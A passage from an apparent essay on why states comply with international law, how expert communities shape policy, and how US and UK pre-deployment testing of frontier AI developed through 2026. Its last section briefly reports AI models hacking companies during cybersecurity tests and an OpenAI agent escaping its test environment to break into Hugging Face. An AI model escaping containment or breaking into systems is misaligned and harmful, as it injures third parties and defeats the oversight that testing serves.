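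The INF Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, are harder to call shallow, and neither had much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom admit that there is no easy answer, but point out that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that its earlier behavior is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. Similarly, nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterward. This is reasonable, but it makes their thesis nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any government that accepts deep cuts must have wanted them already.

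Their evidence from trade is better because the same rules got stricter over time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it. They probably would not have insisted on this change if penalties made no difference.

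The article also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which it treats as the most ambitious arms treaty ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Italian and Japanese cruisers came out about 20 percent heavier than announced. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, though the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. The article is wrong to include the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, because Japan began building it after the treaty had expired. Still, the cruisers show that some governments cheated on purpose.

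Even the tanker rules, a favorite case of the managerial school, were enforced with a penalty. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

The article makes a large concession by attributing more cooperation to new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas than to all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. It sets ideas aside because nobody knows how to use them as a policy tool, whereas governments know how to impose penalties. The article therefore supports taking enforcement seriously, but it doesn't show that states never change what they want.

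### Four explanations without obedience

In *The Limits of International Law*, Goldsmith and Posner (2005) argue that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests and does not pull states toward compliance against those interests. Their claim is about what international law can do by itself. Jack Goldsmith was not indifferent to law, since he had withdrawn the Justice Department's torture memorandum the year before.

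They think four situations account for the behavior that lawyers take for obedience. In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done anyway. Navies may leave enemy fishing boats alone in wartime, for example, because they have better uses for their warships. In coordination, states need a common standard and care less about which one, as with radio frequencies, and once they have settled on one, no state gains by departing from it. In cooperation, each state would gain by cheating but holds back because the other would retaliate. In coercion, a strong state makes a weaker one comply.

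All four have a place among Koh's drivers in England. Coincidence is the same in both schemes, coordination resembles his conformity, and cooperation and coercion both fall under what he calls compliance. Goldsmith and Posner's scheme lacks only his fourth category, obedience. They also doubt that treaties can solve genuine collective problems among many states, because each member can leave it to the others to punish a cheat. A treaty with 150 members would then be mostly a set of coinciding interests and bargains between pairs of states, plus some pressure from strong states.

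Realists add that powerful states decide the content of the rules. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that the supposedly universal principles of his day reflected the interests of the countries that were doing well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a modern example, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to have them. If norms reflect power in this way, a weak state that has "internalized" one has only become used to its position.

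Some norms don't fit this. Middle-sized states and campaigners made the landmine convention without the United States, Russia or China. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is even harder for realists to explain, because Britain was the strongest naval power and had large sugar interests that depended on slavery. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. They attributed it to the votes of religious reformers in a closely divided Parliament. A rationalist could call that a kind of interest, but it was not the national interest that realists have in mind.

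### When does compliance count as evidence?

A small model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let *g* be what a government would gain by breaking a rule. Let *p* be the penalty it expects from outside the country. This includes sanctions. It also includes reputation, retaliation and reciprocity, which the legal scholar Andrew Guzman uses to explain compliance, as Brunnée and Toope note. Let *k* be the resistance from inside the country, such as officials' own convictions, legal advisers' objections, domestic lawsuits and the trouble of rewriting manuals and statutes. The government follows the rule if *g* is less than *p* + *k*.

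*k* is zero if nobody has internalized the rule, and a positive number, say 5, if people have. The numbers have no units and are only for comparing cases.

| Gain from breaking the rule (*g*) | Outside penalty (*p*) | If *k* = 0 | If *k* = 5 | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Nothing about *k* |
| 10 | 7 | Breaks it | Keeps it | Whether *k* is above 3 |
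| 20 | 7 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Only that *k* is below 13 |

When the gain from breaking the rule is 10 and the penalty is 12, the government complies whether or not it has internalized the rule, so its compliance isn't evidence for or against Koh's theory. Most treaty compliance is probably like this, especially because states choose which treaties to join.

Dramatic violations are also less informative than they look. A government that breaks a rule when the gain is 20 may still have internalized it enough to forgo gains below 5, or even below 12. The Baltic states' withdrawal from the landmine convention shows that their commitment was weaker than their fear of Russia, but it doesn't prove that the commitment was empty.

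The useful cases are those where a government would gain more from breaking the rule than it would lose in outside penalties. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 7, a government that complies must have an internal aversion to breaking the rule that outweighs the remaining 3. Researchers looking for internalization should study cases with moderate temptation and weak outside pressure, which rules out many of the famous cases on both sides.

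Even then, the result depends on measuring the penalty, *p*, accurately. If the researcher thought it was 7 when it was 11, the government would have complied even with no internal cost. The rival readings of the ABM dispute, and of China's signature of the test ban, are largely disagreements about how much Congress, allies or world opinion could have done to each government. The Coast Guard's decision to bring a boat of Haitians ashore in 1992 is a clearer case, but the gain from turning away one boat was small, so the internal cost need not have been large.

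The model also wrongly treats a government as a single person weighing gains and losses. The CIA's secrecy after 2001 reduced internal resistance as well as the outside penalty, because it kept likely objectors from finding out. How hard a norm is to break therefore depends partly on which officials are involved in the decision.

### Is the internal cost just interest?

A rationalist can accept all of this and reply that *k* is interest too. An official who fears prosecution or a minister who fears losing an election is weighing their own interests. Governments often create such risks deliberately. Some governments with a history of civil war, for instance, may have joined the International Criminal Court because accepting the risk of prosecution made their promises to avoid atrocities more believable to their opponents. A legislature that writes a treaty into statute may want to bind the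 next president, and an industry that has paid to meet a standard will lobby to keep it.

Goldsmith and Posner define state interest more strictly, excluding any preference for obeying international law. They think that saying a state complies because it likes to comply explains nothing. This is a fair warning to Koh's side. If compliance is the only evidence of an internal cost, adding *k* to the model just makes the model fit the outcome. There has to be other evidence of the cost, such as internal memoranda, budgets, or a difference between countries with strong and weak courts.

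But the origin of a penalty is separate from its effect. Suppose a government in 1995 writes a rule into law to reassure a trading partner, and this creates an internal penalty of 5 for breaking it. Twenty years later the partner matters less, the gain from breaking the rule is 10 and the outside penalty is 7. The new government would like to break the rule, but the two penalties total 12, so it complies. The earlier government's interest explains why the internal penalty exists, but that penalty now works against the interest of its successor. This difference matters for judging whether a treaty will last.

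The new government can also try to remove the obstacles to breaking the rule. Without them, breaking it would be worth 3 a year. If repealing the statute and overcoming the objectors meant a one-time loss of 6, the government would recover that in two years, so it should go ahead if it expects to stay in power longer. On this account, internalization looks like a delay whose length depends on how hard the arrangements are to dismantle. This fits the second Trump administration fairly well. It dismissed government lawyers quickly and with little difficulty, whereas leaving NATO would have meant defying a statute.

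Brunnée and Toope see obligation as a real commitment and reject the rationalist idea that states choose it to signal that their promises are credible. The two accounts imply different behavior in secret. A signal is worth sending only if somebody might see it, so a state that is only signaling should cheat when it is sure nobody will find out, while a committed state should still hold back. This difference is hard to test because researchers usually learn about secret restraint only decades later, from archives, and about secret cheating only if someone leaks it.

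A further difficulty for the rationalist is that the outside penalty often depends on what other people have internalized. When people in democracies learn that foreign combatants are following the laws of war, they approve of those combatants more, in part because they think it is morally right to fight that way. A government may seek this approval entirely out of self-interest, but what it can gain depends on other people's moral views. The pressure to conform that Goodman and Jinks describe works the same way, since a state loses standing only if others really think less of it. An analyst who explains one government's compliance by the disapproval it would face still has to explain why others would disapprove.

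### Refusing the United States

In most cases the norm and outside pressure favor the same behavior, so their effects are hard to separate. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, found a case where they conflicted. After the International Criminal Court was established in 2002, the United States asked both members and nonmembers to sign agreements promising not to surrender Americans to it. Under a 2002 American law, members that refused could lose military aid, although NATO allies and some others were exempt. In July 2003 the United States suspended aid to 35 countries.

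A member without an exemption that refused to sign stood by the court at a cost. Costa Rica refused and asked to be spared the freeze. Botswana, also a member, signed, but its government denied this for days before admitting it. About a hundred governments eventually signed, so American pressure clearly worked on many of them.

Kelley compared the governments that signed with those that refused, and looked at the reasons given for refusing. American power and the threat to military aid explained some of the signatures but not the whole pattern. Many of the governments that refused stressed the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word. She concluded that states' preferences are partly normative, and that treaties both screen out states that would not have complied and constrain the states that join.

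The link with the rule of law is the most interesting part because it gives a sign, separate from compliance itself, of domestic resistance to breaking a rule. A country whose courts and officials are used to keeping rules at home should find it harder to break an international one, as Koh's theory would predict. The link gives less support to the view that pressure to conform explains most compliance, since Washington was offering states a respectable group of signatories to join.

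I would still not treat the case as proof. A government that refused for other reasons would also have talked about morality. The European Union, the Council of Europe and a joint assembly of European, African, Caribbean and Pacific legislators all defended the court against the American requests, so many governments faced outside pressure in both directions. A country hoping to join the European Union could refuse the United States out of self-interest. A government could also argue that signing broke no promise, because the United States relied on a provision in the court's own statute. The penalty was also temporary. In 2006 the American government began lifting the restrictions, which were damaging its relations with foreign armed forces, and some governments may have guessed that it would. The strongest evidence comes from members that had little to gain from Europe and needed American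 aid.

The court has since faced harder tests. The law and policy site Just Security (2025) describes American sanctions on several of its judges and its chief prosecutor, Russian arrest warrants for its officials, and withdrawals by members that the court was examining. Burundi and the Philippines both left while under examination. For a leader who might go on trial, the gain from leaving is far larger than a military aid package, so these exits resemble the bottom row of the table. They are consistent with Kelley's finding, but they suggest that the states she studied gave up fairly little to keep their commitment.

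### Asking voters and officials

Researchers can also address this problem with survey experiments. They describe the same situation to everyone, tell a random half that a policy would break international law, and compare the answers. Since the gain and the circumstances are identical, any difference should come from the law.

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, did this with Americans' views on the torture of captured fighters. Telling people about legal commitments reduced support for torture, and the effect was strongest where the pressure to use torture was greatest, which is when the norm is most needed. Describing the commitment as binding made little difference. The precision of the rule and whether a third party enforced it mattered more. This partly supports Franck on clear rules and counts somewhat against theories that rely mainly on a sense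 of legal obligation.

Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, ran similar experiments in 2008 on American voters and British policymakers. Both groups were more likely to oppose a policy when they heard it would violate international law. The British results are particularly useful because participants in most of the other experiments will never have to make such decisions.

These studies may not measure commitment to the law. A respondent may object to breaking a treaty because it is wrong, or because other countries would retaliate or stop trusting the respondent's country. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton tested whether public opinion could press a democracy to keep the laws of war, and found qualified support for this when people expected the other side to keep them too. Such voters could still restrain their government, but they would be enforcing a bargain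 and might stop if the enemy broke it.

Survey evidence suggests that many Americans weigh the military advantages of using nuclear weapons. Many scholars had argued that a taboo prevents their use, meaning that people reject the idea without weighing its advantages. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did.

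In the model's terms, nearly everyone kept to the norm when breaking it gained nothing, and many abandoned it as the gain grew. Those who still opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that others might use against the United States or its allies, a fear that counts as part of the outside penalty. In a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino, a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

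Wallace's finding is not directly comparable with those of the nuclear experiments. He varied what people knew about the law and left the military benefit to the scenario, while the nuclear experiments varied the benefit and hardly mentioned law. Together, they suggest that a legal rule can shift opinion somewhat and that a large enough advantage can shift it back, which is roughly what we would expect if *k* were small and positive.

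Leaders may not react like the public. Reid Pauly studied records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and reported in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the opponent can't explain their reluctance in those cases, but worries about reputation and military usefulness might. The players also knew it was a game. More generally, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and ordinary citizens and found that researchers tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Surveys of the public are therefore a better guide to how officials react than skeptics assume, but officials answering a questionnaire aren't dealing with a rival government or an agency that is waiting for their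 orders.

None of the experiments shows how long an effect lasts. Respondents read about a treaty and answer a question minutes later, whereas internalization is supposed to survive for years without a reminder. The surveys can show that people hold views that could support a norm, but not that a ministry has built those views into its routines.

### Where interest works best

Koh conceded part of this argument in the 1990s. He thought explanations based on state interest worked best in trade and arms control, where governments are still the main actors. They worked less well in fields such as human rights and the environment, where campaigners, companies and other private actors deal with one another repeatedly and have many different goals.

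An agreement on advanced AI would fall partly on each side of Koh's line. Like an arms treaty, it would ask states to give up an advantage over rivals, and like a trade agreement, it would affect some of their most valuable companies. By that reasoning, its drafters should expect state interest to explain most of what governments do. But private companies build the technology, and their researchers move between firms and talk to colleagues abroad, so Koh's process would have more people to work through than it had in nuclear arms control. His concession was about who the main players are, though, and having many private players doesn't help much if they all have strong reasons to break the rule.

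If a treaty required developers to run tests that they were already running for their own reasons, nearly all of them would comply, but their compliance would not show whether they had internalized the rule. A better test would be a rule that delayed a valuable release by several months while a foreign competitor went ahead. If a government held its own company to that rule when it could have quietly granted an exemption, the model implies that the internal cost of breaking the rule would have to be substantial.

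Drafters should also avoid relying too heavily on internalization. Suppose the penalty for secretly training a banned model is 14 and the chance of getting caught is 50 percent. The expected penalty is then 7. If the gain is 10, a government will keep the rule only if breaking it also carries an internal penalty above 3. If better inspection raises the chance of getting caught to 90 percent, the expected penalty is 12.6, and even a government with no commitment to the rule should keep it. Inspection can therefore replace a good deal of internalization, and governments can probably set it up faster. An internalized norm would still be useful for conduct that inspectors miss, such as a company reporting a weak test as a thorough one.

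The gain from breaking a limit may not stay at 10, because it rises each year as AI systems become more useful to armies and economies. A rule that states could easily keep when they signed it could reach the bottom row of the table before they have had time to get used to it. Lowering the gain may then improve compliance more than raising the penalty. If each side can see that the other is not racing ahead, it has less to win by cheating and less to fear from keeping its word. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also raise the possibility of starting with a few states that can accept strict limits and enforce them on each other, though this leaves others out. For AI, that would work only if the group included all the leading developers.

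## How have expert communities changed what governments do?

A government can judge whether a rule serves its interests only if it understands the problem the rule is meant to solve. In 1974 no government knew what spray cans were doing to the upper atmosphere, and few ministers could have followed the chemistry. Governments depended on specialists to tell them whether there was a problem.

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called a group of such specialists an epistemic community. He meant a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they have to share four things, illustrated here by the scientists who worked on the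 ozone layer:

- values that give them a reason to act, such as a duty to protect future generations
- beliefs about causes, such as that chlorine from certain industrial chemicals destroys ozone
- standards of evidence, such as which measurements and models to trust
- a policy aim, such as cutting production of those chemicals

Whaling shows how an epistemic community differs from the groups around it. A study by M. J. Peterson in the same issue separates the cetologists, who study whales, from the whaling industry's managers and from environmental campaigners. The managers were a lobby with a shared economic interest. The campaigners were closer to an advocacy network, whose members share a value, and someone who thinks killing whales is wrong can still think so when whales are plentiful. Haas, by contrast, expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if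 new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes. This is a demanding expectation, and researchers can rarely check it, because the evidence would have to emerge while the experts still had influence.

Economists share training and methods but want different policies, so Haas would not count the whole profession as one epistemic community, though he might count the Keynesians as one. He thinks government agencies mostly want to protect their missions and budgets.

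### From uncertainty to routine

Haas's explanation starts with officials who don't know enough to choose a policy. They may lack facts about the situation, or the general knowledge to predict what each option would do. They don't always realize this, so it often takes a crisis or a failed policy to make them ask for help. Sometimes experts prompt them to ask by publishing an alarming result.

The experts then explain what is causing a problem, which can change what a government thinks it wants. If marine scientists tell a minister that most of the pollution on a beach came down a river, the minister has reason to worry less about foreign tankers and more about the country's own factories. Experts also point out who would gain and lose from a policy, and they narrow politicians' options by dismissing some as unworkable.

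Experts' advice has more effect once some of them hold government posts, where they can draft briefing papers and join delegations. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources, which created many new posts to fill. A government that has accepted the experts' view may press it on other governments, and an international secretariat can spread it to many countries at once.

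After that the view can become routine, because organizations seldom reconsider a choice until something goes wrong. In the 1970s, for example, Norway's oil ministry gave offshore rigs the same safety regulations it had earlier applied to tankers. Haas expects such institutions to keep cooperation going even after the powerful states that first supported it lose their dominance. Koh's theory relies on similar habits, but Haas's explanation begins earlier, before there is a treaty to internalize.

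Expert agreement doesn't always lead to cooperation. For international commodity agreements, new research convinced people that governments would not gain by cooperating, and attempts to cooperate collapsed.

### Strategists, scientists and the Soviet Union

Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so officials had to rely on theory to understand how one might start. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the ABM Treaty to an American community of strategists and scientists who supplied that theory. Many worked at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Around 1960 they argued that two enemies would both be safer if neither could gain by striking first, and that each might therefore benefit from agreeing to limit its own weapons, including its defenses.

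Some of them soon had influence in Washington. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Others took the argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting since 1957. At the 1964 conference in India, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper against missile defenses. The Soviet government was not convinced. When President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the subject in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the problem, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

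Adler concludes that the American ideas shaped political leaders' expectations, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. This account helps explain why the two governments limited defenses, which most people would assume are harmless, but it explains Soviet motives less well. By 1970 the United States was building its own missile defense, and Soviet leaders had good reason to want to stop a rival with better technology. They could have understood the American theory and still signed mainly for that reason.

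Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, looked more closely at the Soviet side. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argued that Soviet scientists and doctors with Western contacts had influenced their government's decisions on nuclear testing and missile defense. For example, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped arrange for American seismologists to install instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. The Americans were working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. Until then, Moscow had resisted monitoring on its territory for decades.

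Evangelista also found that the experts' influence depended on the political system. In the centralized Soviet state, very few people could reach the leader, but if they convinced him, he could impose the policy on everyone. As the system opened up, experts and their opponents both had more ways to be heard, and it became harder to turn advice into policy. Events in the 1990s fit this pattern. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the scientists and strategists behind American–Russian nuclear cooperation in that decade, notes that many of the programs looked promising but eventually faltered.

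Gorbachev chose to listen to Velikhov, but he also wanted to spend less on weapons, so it is hard to tell whether the scientists changed his mind or gave him good arguments for what he already wanted to do. Scientific training alone doesn't make people defend a rule. Thousands of Soviet biologists secretly developed weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention after their country had joined it.

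### Pollution in the Mediterranean

In the early 1970s, many Mediterranean governments thought of marine pollution mainly as oil from ships. Ecologists and marine scientists, many of them working with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), thought it also came from factories, sewers and farms, and reached the sea through rivers and the air. In 1976 the coastal states signed the Barcelona Convention, with protocols on dumping and on oil emergencies. A 1980 protocol covered pollution from land, which was much more expensive to control because each country had to regulate its own industry and towns.

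Haas studied this change in an article and then in his book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). He found that governments supported the plan more strongly and did more at home where members of the ecological community had gained posts in the national administration. In Algeria, his most striking case, the government had at first seen pollution control as a threat to industrial development, but it came to support the plan after marine scientists and environmental officials gained influence.

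The comparison between countries makes this better evidence than a single success story. But UNEP also gave equipment and training to laboratories in poorer countries, so their governments had a material reason to take part as well as a scientific one. Haas also notes that several groups of the scientists were allies of the community rather than members, because they shared only some of its beliefs about causes and some of its policy concerns.

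A government may also accept the experts' view of a problem and then do little about it. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, separate the creation of the Mediterranean plan from its later operation. This is sensible because a few well-placed officials can get a protocol signed, but treating a city's sewage takes many years of spending. Policymakers in the region have also tended to choose measures that their institutions could manage, without working out whether those measures were enough to protect the sea.

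### Ozone and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, suggested that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. An international convention followed in 1985, but it required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to end both almost entirely.

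*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers influenced the timing and strictness of controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded some individuals and took over some of governments' decision-making channels. Haas thinks they had the greatest effect through the United States and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, because the actions of those two changed the situation for every other government and company.

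The experts' authority mattered because the evidence was incomplete when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists established only later, in March 1988, that CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. Less than two weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had other reasons to change its position. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that its pursuit of profit helped shape the agreement, along with the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont already knew of promising substitutes. But the substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. An international rule would create a market for the new chemicals. It would also restrict DuPont's foreign competitors, which American law alone would not.

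Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes a similar reversal at ICI, the leading British producer, and says that both companies did much to shape their governments' negotiating positions. Their influence helps explain why the British and French governments resisted deep cuts in 1986 and 1987 while the Americans pushed for them. The science can't explain this difference, because officials in London, Paris and Washington could read the same research.

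Commercial interest can't explain the whole case either. Without the scientists, there would have been no threat of regulation and no reason to replace a product that worked. Company scientists also played a part, and Haas says they stood by their findings when this went against their employer's immediate interests. Substitutes then made it much cheaper for DuPont and the American government to accept the scientists' advice.

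### Do governments listen only when it suits them?

Realists suspect that expert advice succeeds when powerful people already want what the experts recommend. Climate change is an awkward comparison for Haas's theory because governments have done much less about it, even though scientists have long agreed on the main causes of warming. But the remedy for warming also affects the whole economy. Haas accepts part of the realists' criticism, writing that officials may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made and may blame them if it turns out badly. He also says the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts.

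John Ikenberry's study in the same special issue supports the critics. He examined the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the economic order after the Second World War. According to Haas, the study indicates that experts could agree only on matters removed from political struggle.

Haas replies that in a new situation leaders often don't know which policy would serve them, so they can't simply pick the advice that suits their interests. Experts brought in for political reasons may also take a policy further than their patrons intended. This reply is convincing for the early years of a problem such as ozone, but less so once companies and ministries have worked out what a rule would cost them and can hire their own experts.

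Another objection is that the theory assumes a consensus that experts often lack. Haas himself observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into rival camps, politics tends to settle the issue. Adler describes the strategists he studied as factions that found common ground mainly against shared opponents. Donald Brennan, who edited an influential book on arms control in 1961, later attacked the ABM Treaty, and experts took both sides in the dispute over its meaning that began in 1985. Adler's case suggests that a community can be effective without agreeing on everything, but it doesn't show how much disagreement is too much. That would matter for AI researchers, who disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

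Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Haas says he is studying their political influence, not whether their advice is correct. He cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued that a widespread belief in the advantages of attacking first helped cause the First World War. Some critics add that handing decisions to specialists gives the public less say.

Expert influence is also difficult to separate from ordinary bargaining. James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, argued in the 1992 issue that an epistemic community can be seen as a coalition of believers trying to win over enough others. Its ideas matter partly because they change which deals the parties think would benefit them. This makes Haas's theory and bargaining theory more compatible, but it also makes a successful treaty poor evidence for one over the other.

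The problem is worse because these communities can include government officials. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina and Rowland alongside Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators in Montreal. If officials count as members once they adopt the experts' view, the community influences government partly by definition.

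Haas proposes a careful, slow remedy. Researchers should identify an expert community's members and their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews, then trace whom they advised and when. They should compare governments that had active experts with governments that did not, and look at policy before, during and after the experts' involvement. They should also ask what else officials might have done. In the ozone case, researchers would need to find out what Benedick thought before he met the scientists.

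Later researchers broadened the concept more than they tested it. Reviewing Mediterranean cooperation forty years after it began, Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer found that scholars still use the idea widely and now apply it from local to global politics and to many subjects besides the environment. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that it had barely developed since 1992, because most studies examined a single case and considered only scientists. She wanted researchers to include other professionals and study relations within each community, since a cohesive group should be more persuasive than a divided one. That prediction would be useful if researchers measured cohesion before they knew which groups had succeeded. Otherwise they could easily mistake a group's success for evidence that its members had agreed.

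## How far has testing AI models before release become a norm?

AI researchers have warned for years that capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks. Governments have responded mainly by asking to examine such models early. In pre-deployment testing, the developer or outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. No treaty requires this, but if companies test regularly and feel they have to explain when they don't, a future treaty could build on an existing norm.

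### From pledges to agreements

The practice slightly predates the summit usually credited with it. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration they would test their models before release. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists internal and external testing, done partly by independent experts, among their promises.

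Two months later Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, write that companies had previously only briefed officials about risks, and that at Bletchley they committed to independent testing of their latest models. This slightly overstates the change, given the earlier American pledges, but Bletchley did bring governments in as testers. China signed the summit's general declaration but not its separate statement on testing.

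Britain and the United States both set up government-backed safety institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

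In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given British testers the early access they had promised at Bletchley. At the next summit, in Seoul that May, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made more detailed promises. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment, to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish a policy explaining all this by February 2025. On outside testing, they promised only to take external evaluations into account "as appropriate". At the same summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes.

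In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the agreements, although MeriTalk reports that it renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The practice had therefore survived a change of party in the White House, even though the new administration had promised to remove restrictions on AI companies.

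NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that now let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward, and do research with their developers. Developers often hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

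The companies chose to sign these agreements and can decide what to do about the results. NIST describes any product changes as voluntary, and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release. A developer could therefore hand over a model, learn that it has a dangerous ability and release it anyway. The public might not know, because the announcement doesn't commit the center to publishing its findings.

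### The framework that stayed secret

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the announcement of this limit to the White House's decision to back some safety measures after resisting them. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

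Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it is narrower than the May agreements, which cover national security risks in general.

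Government and industry bargained over how long the review could take. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Everyone could accept testing in principle, but companies resisted once it could delay a product by three months. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states readily comply with agreements that require little change in their behavior.

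It's also unclear how voluntary the review is. TechTarget points out that companies that work for federal agencies, or want to, may find it hard to refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards.

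The White House finished the detailed framework in early August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Meta disclosed a similar breach that week. These incidents strengthened the case for testing but also showed that a badly contained test can do harm.

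On August 4 officials went through the framework with selected companies and said they would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of its contents, based on accounts from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The framework applies to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

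Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies left out of the discussions might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds critics' warning that Washington might be quietly giving some companies a head start. A secret rule fails Fuller's test of publicity. It is also hard to spread through pressure to conform, since other governments and smaller developers don't know what to copy.

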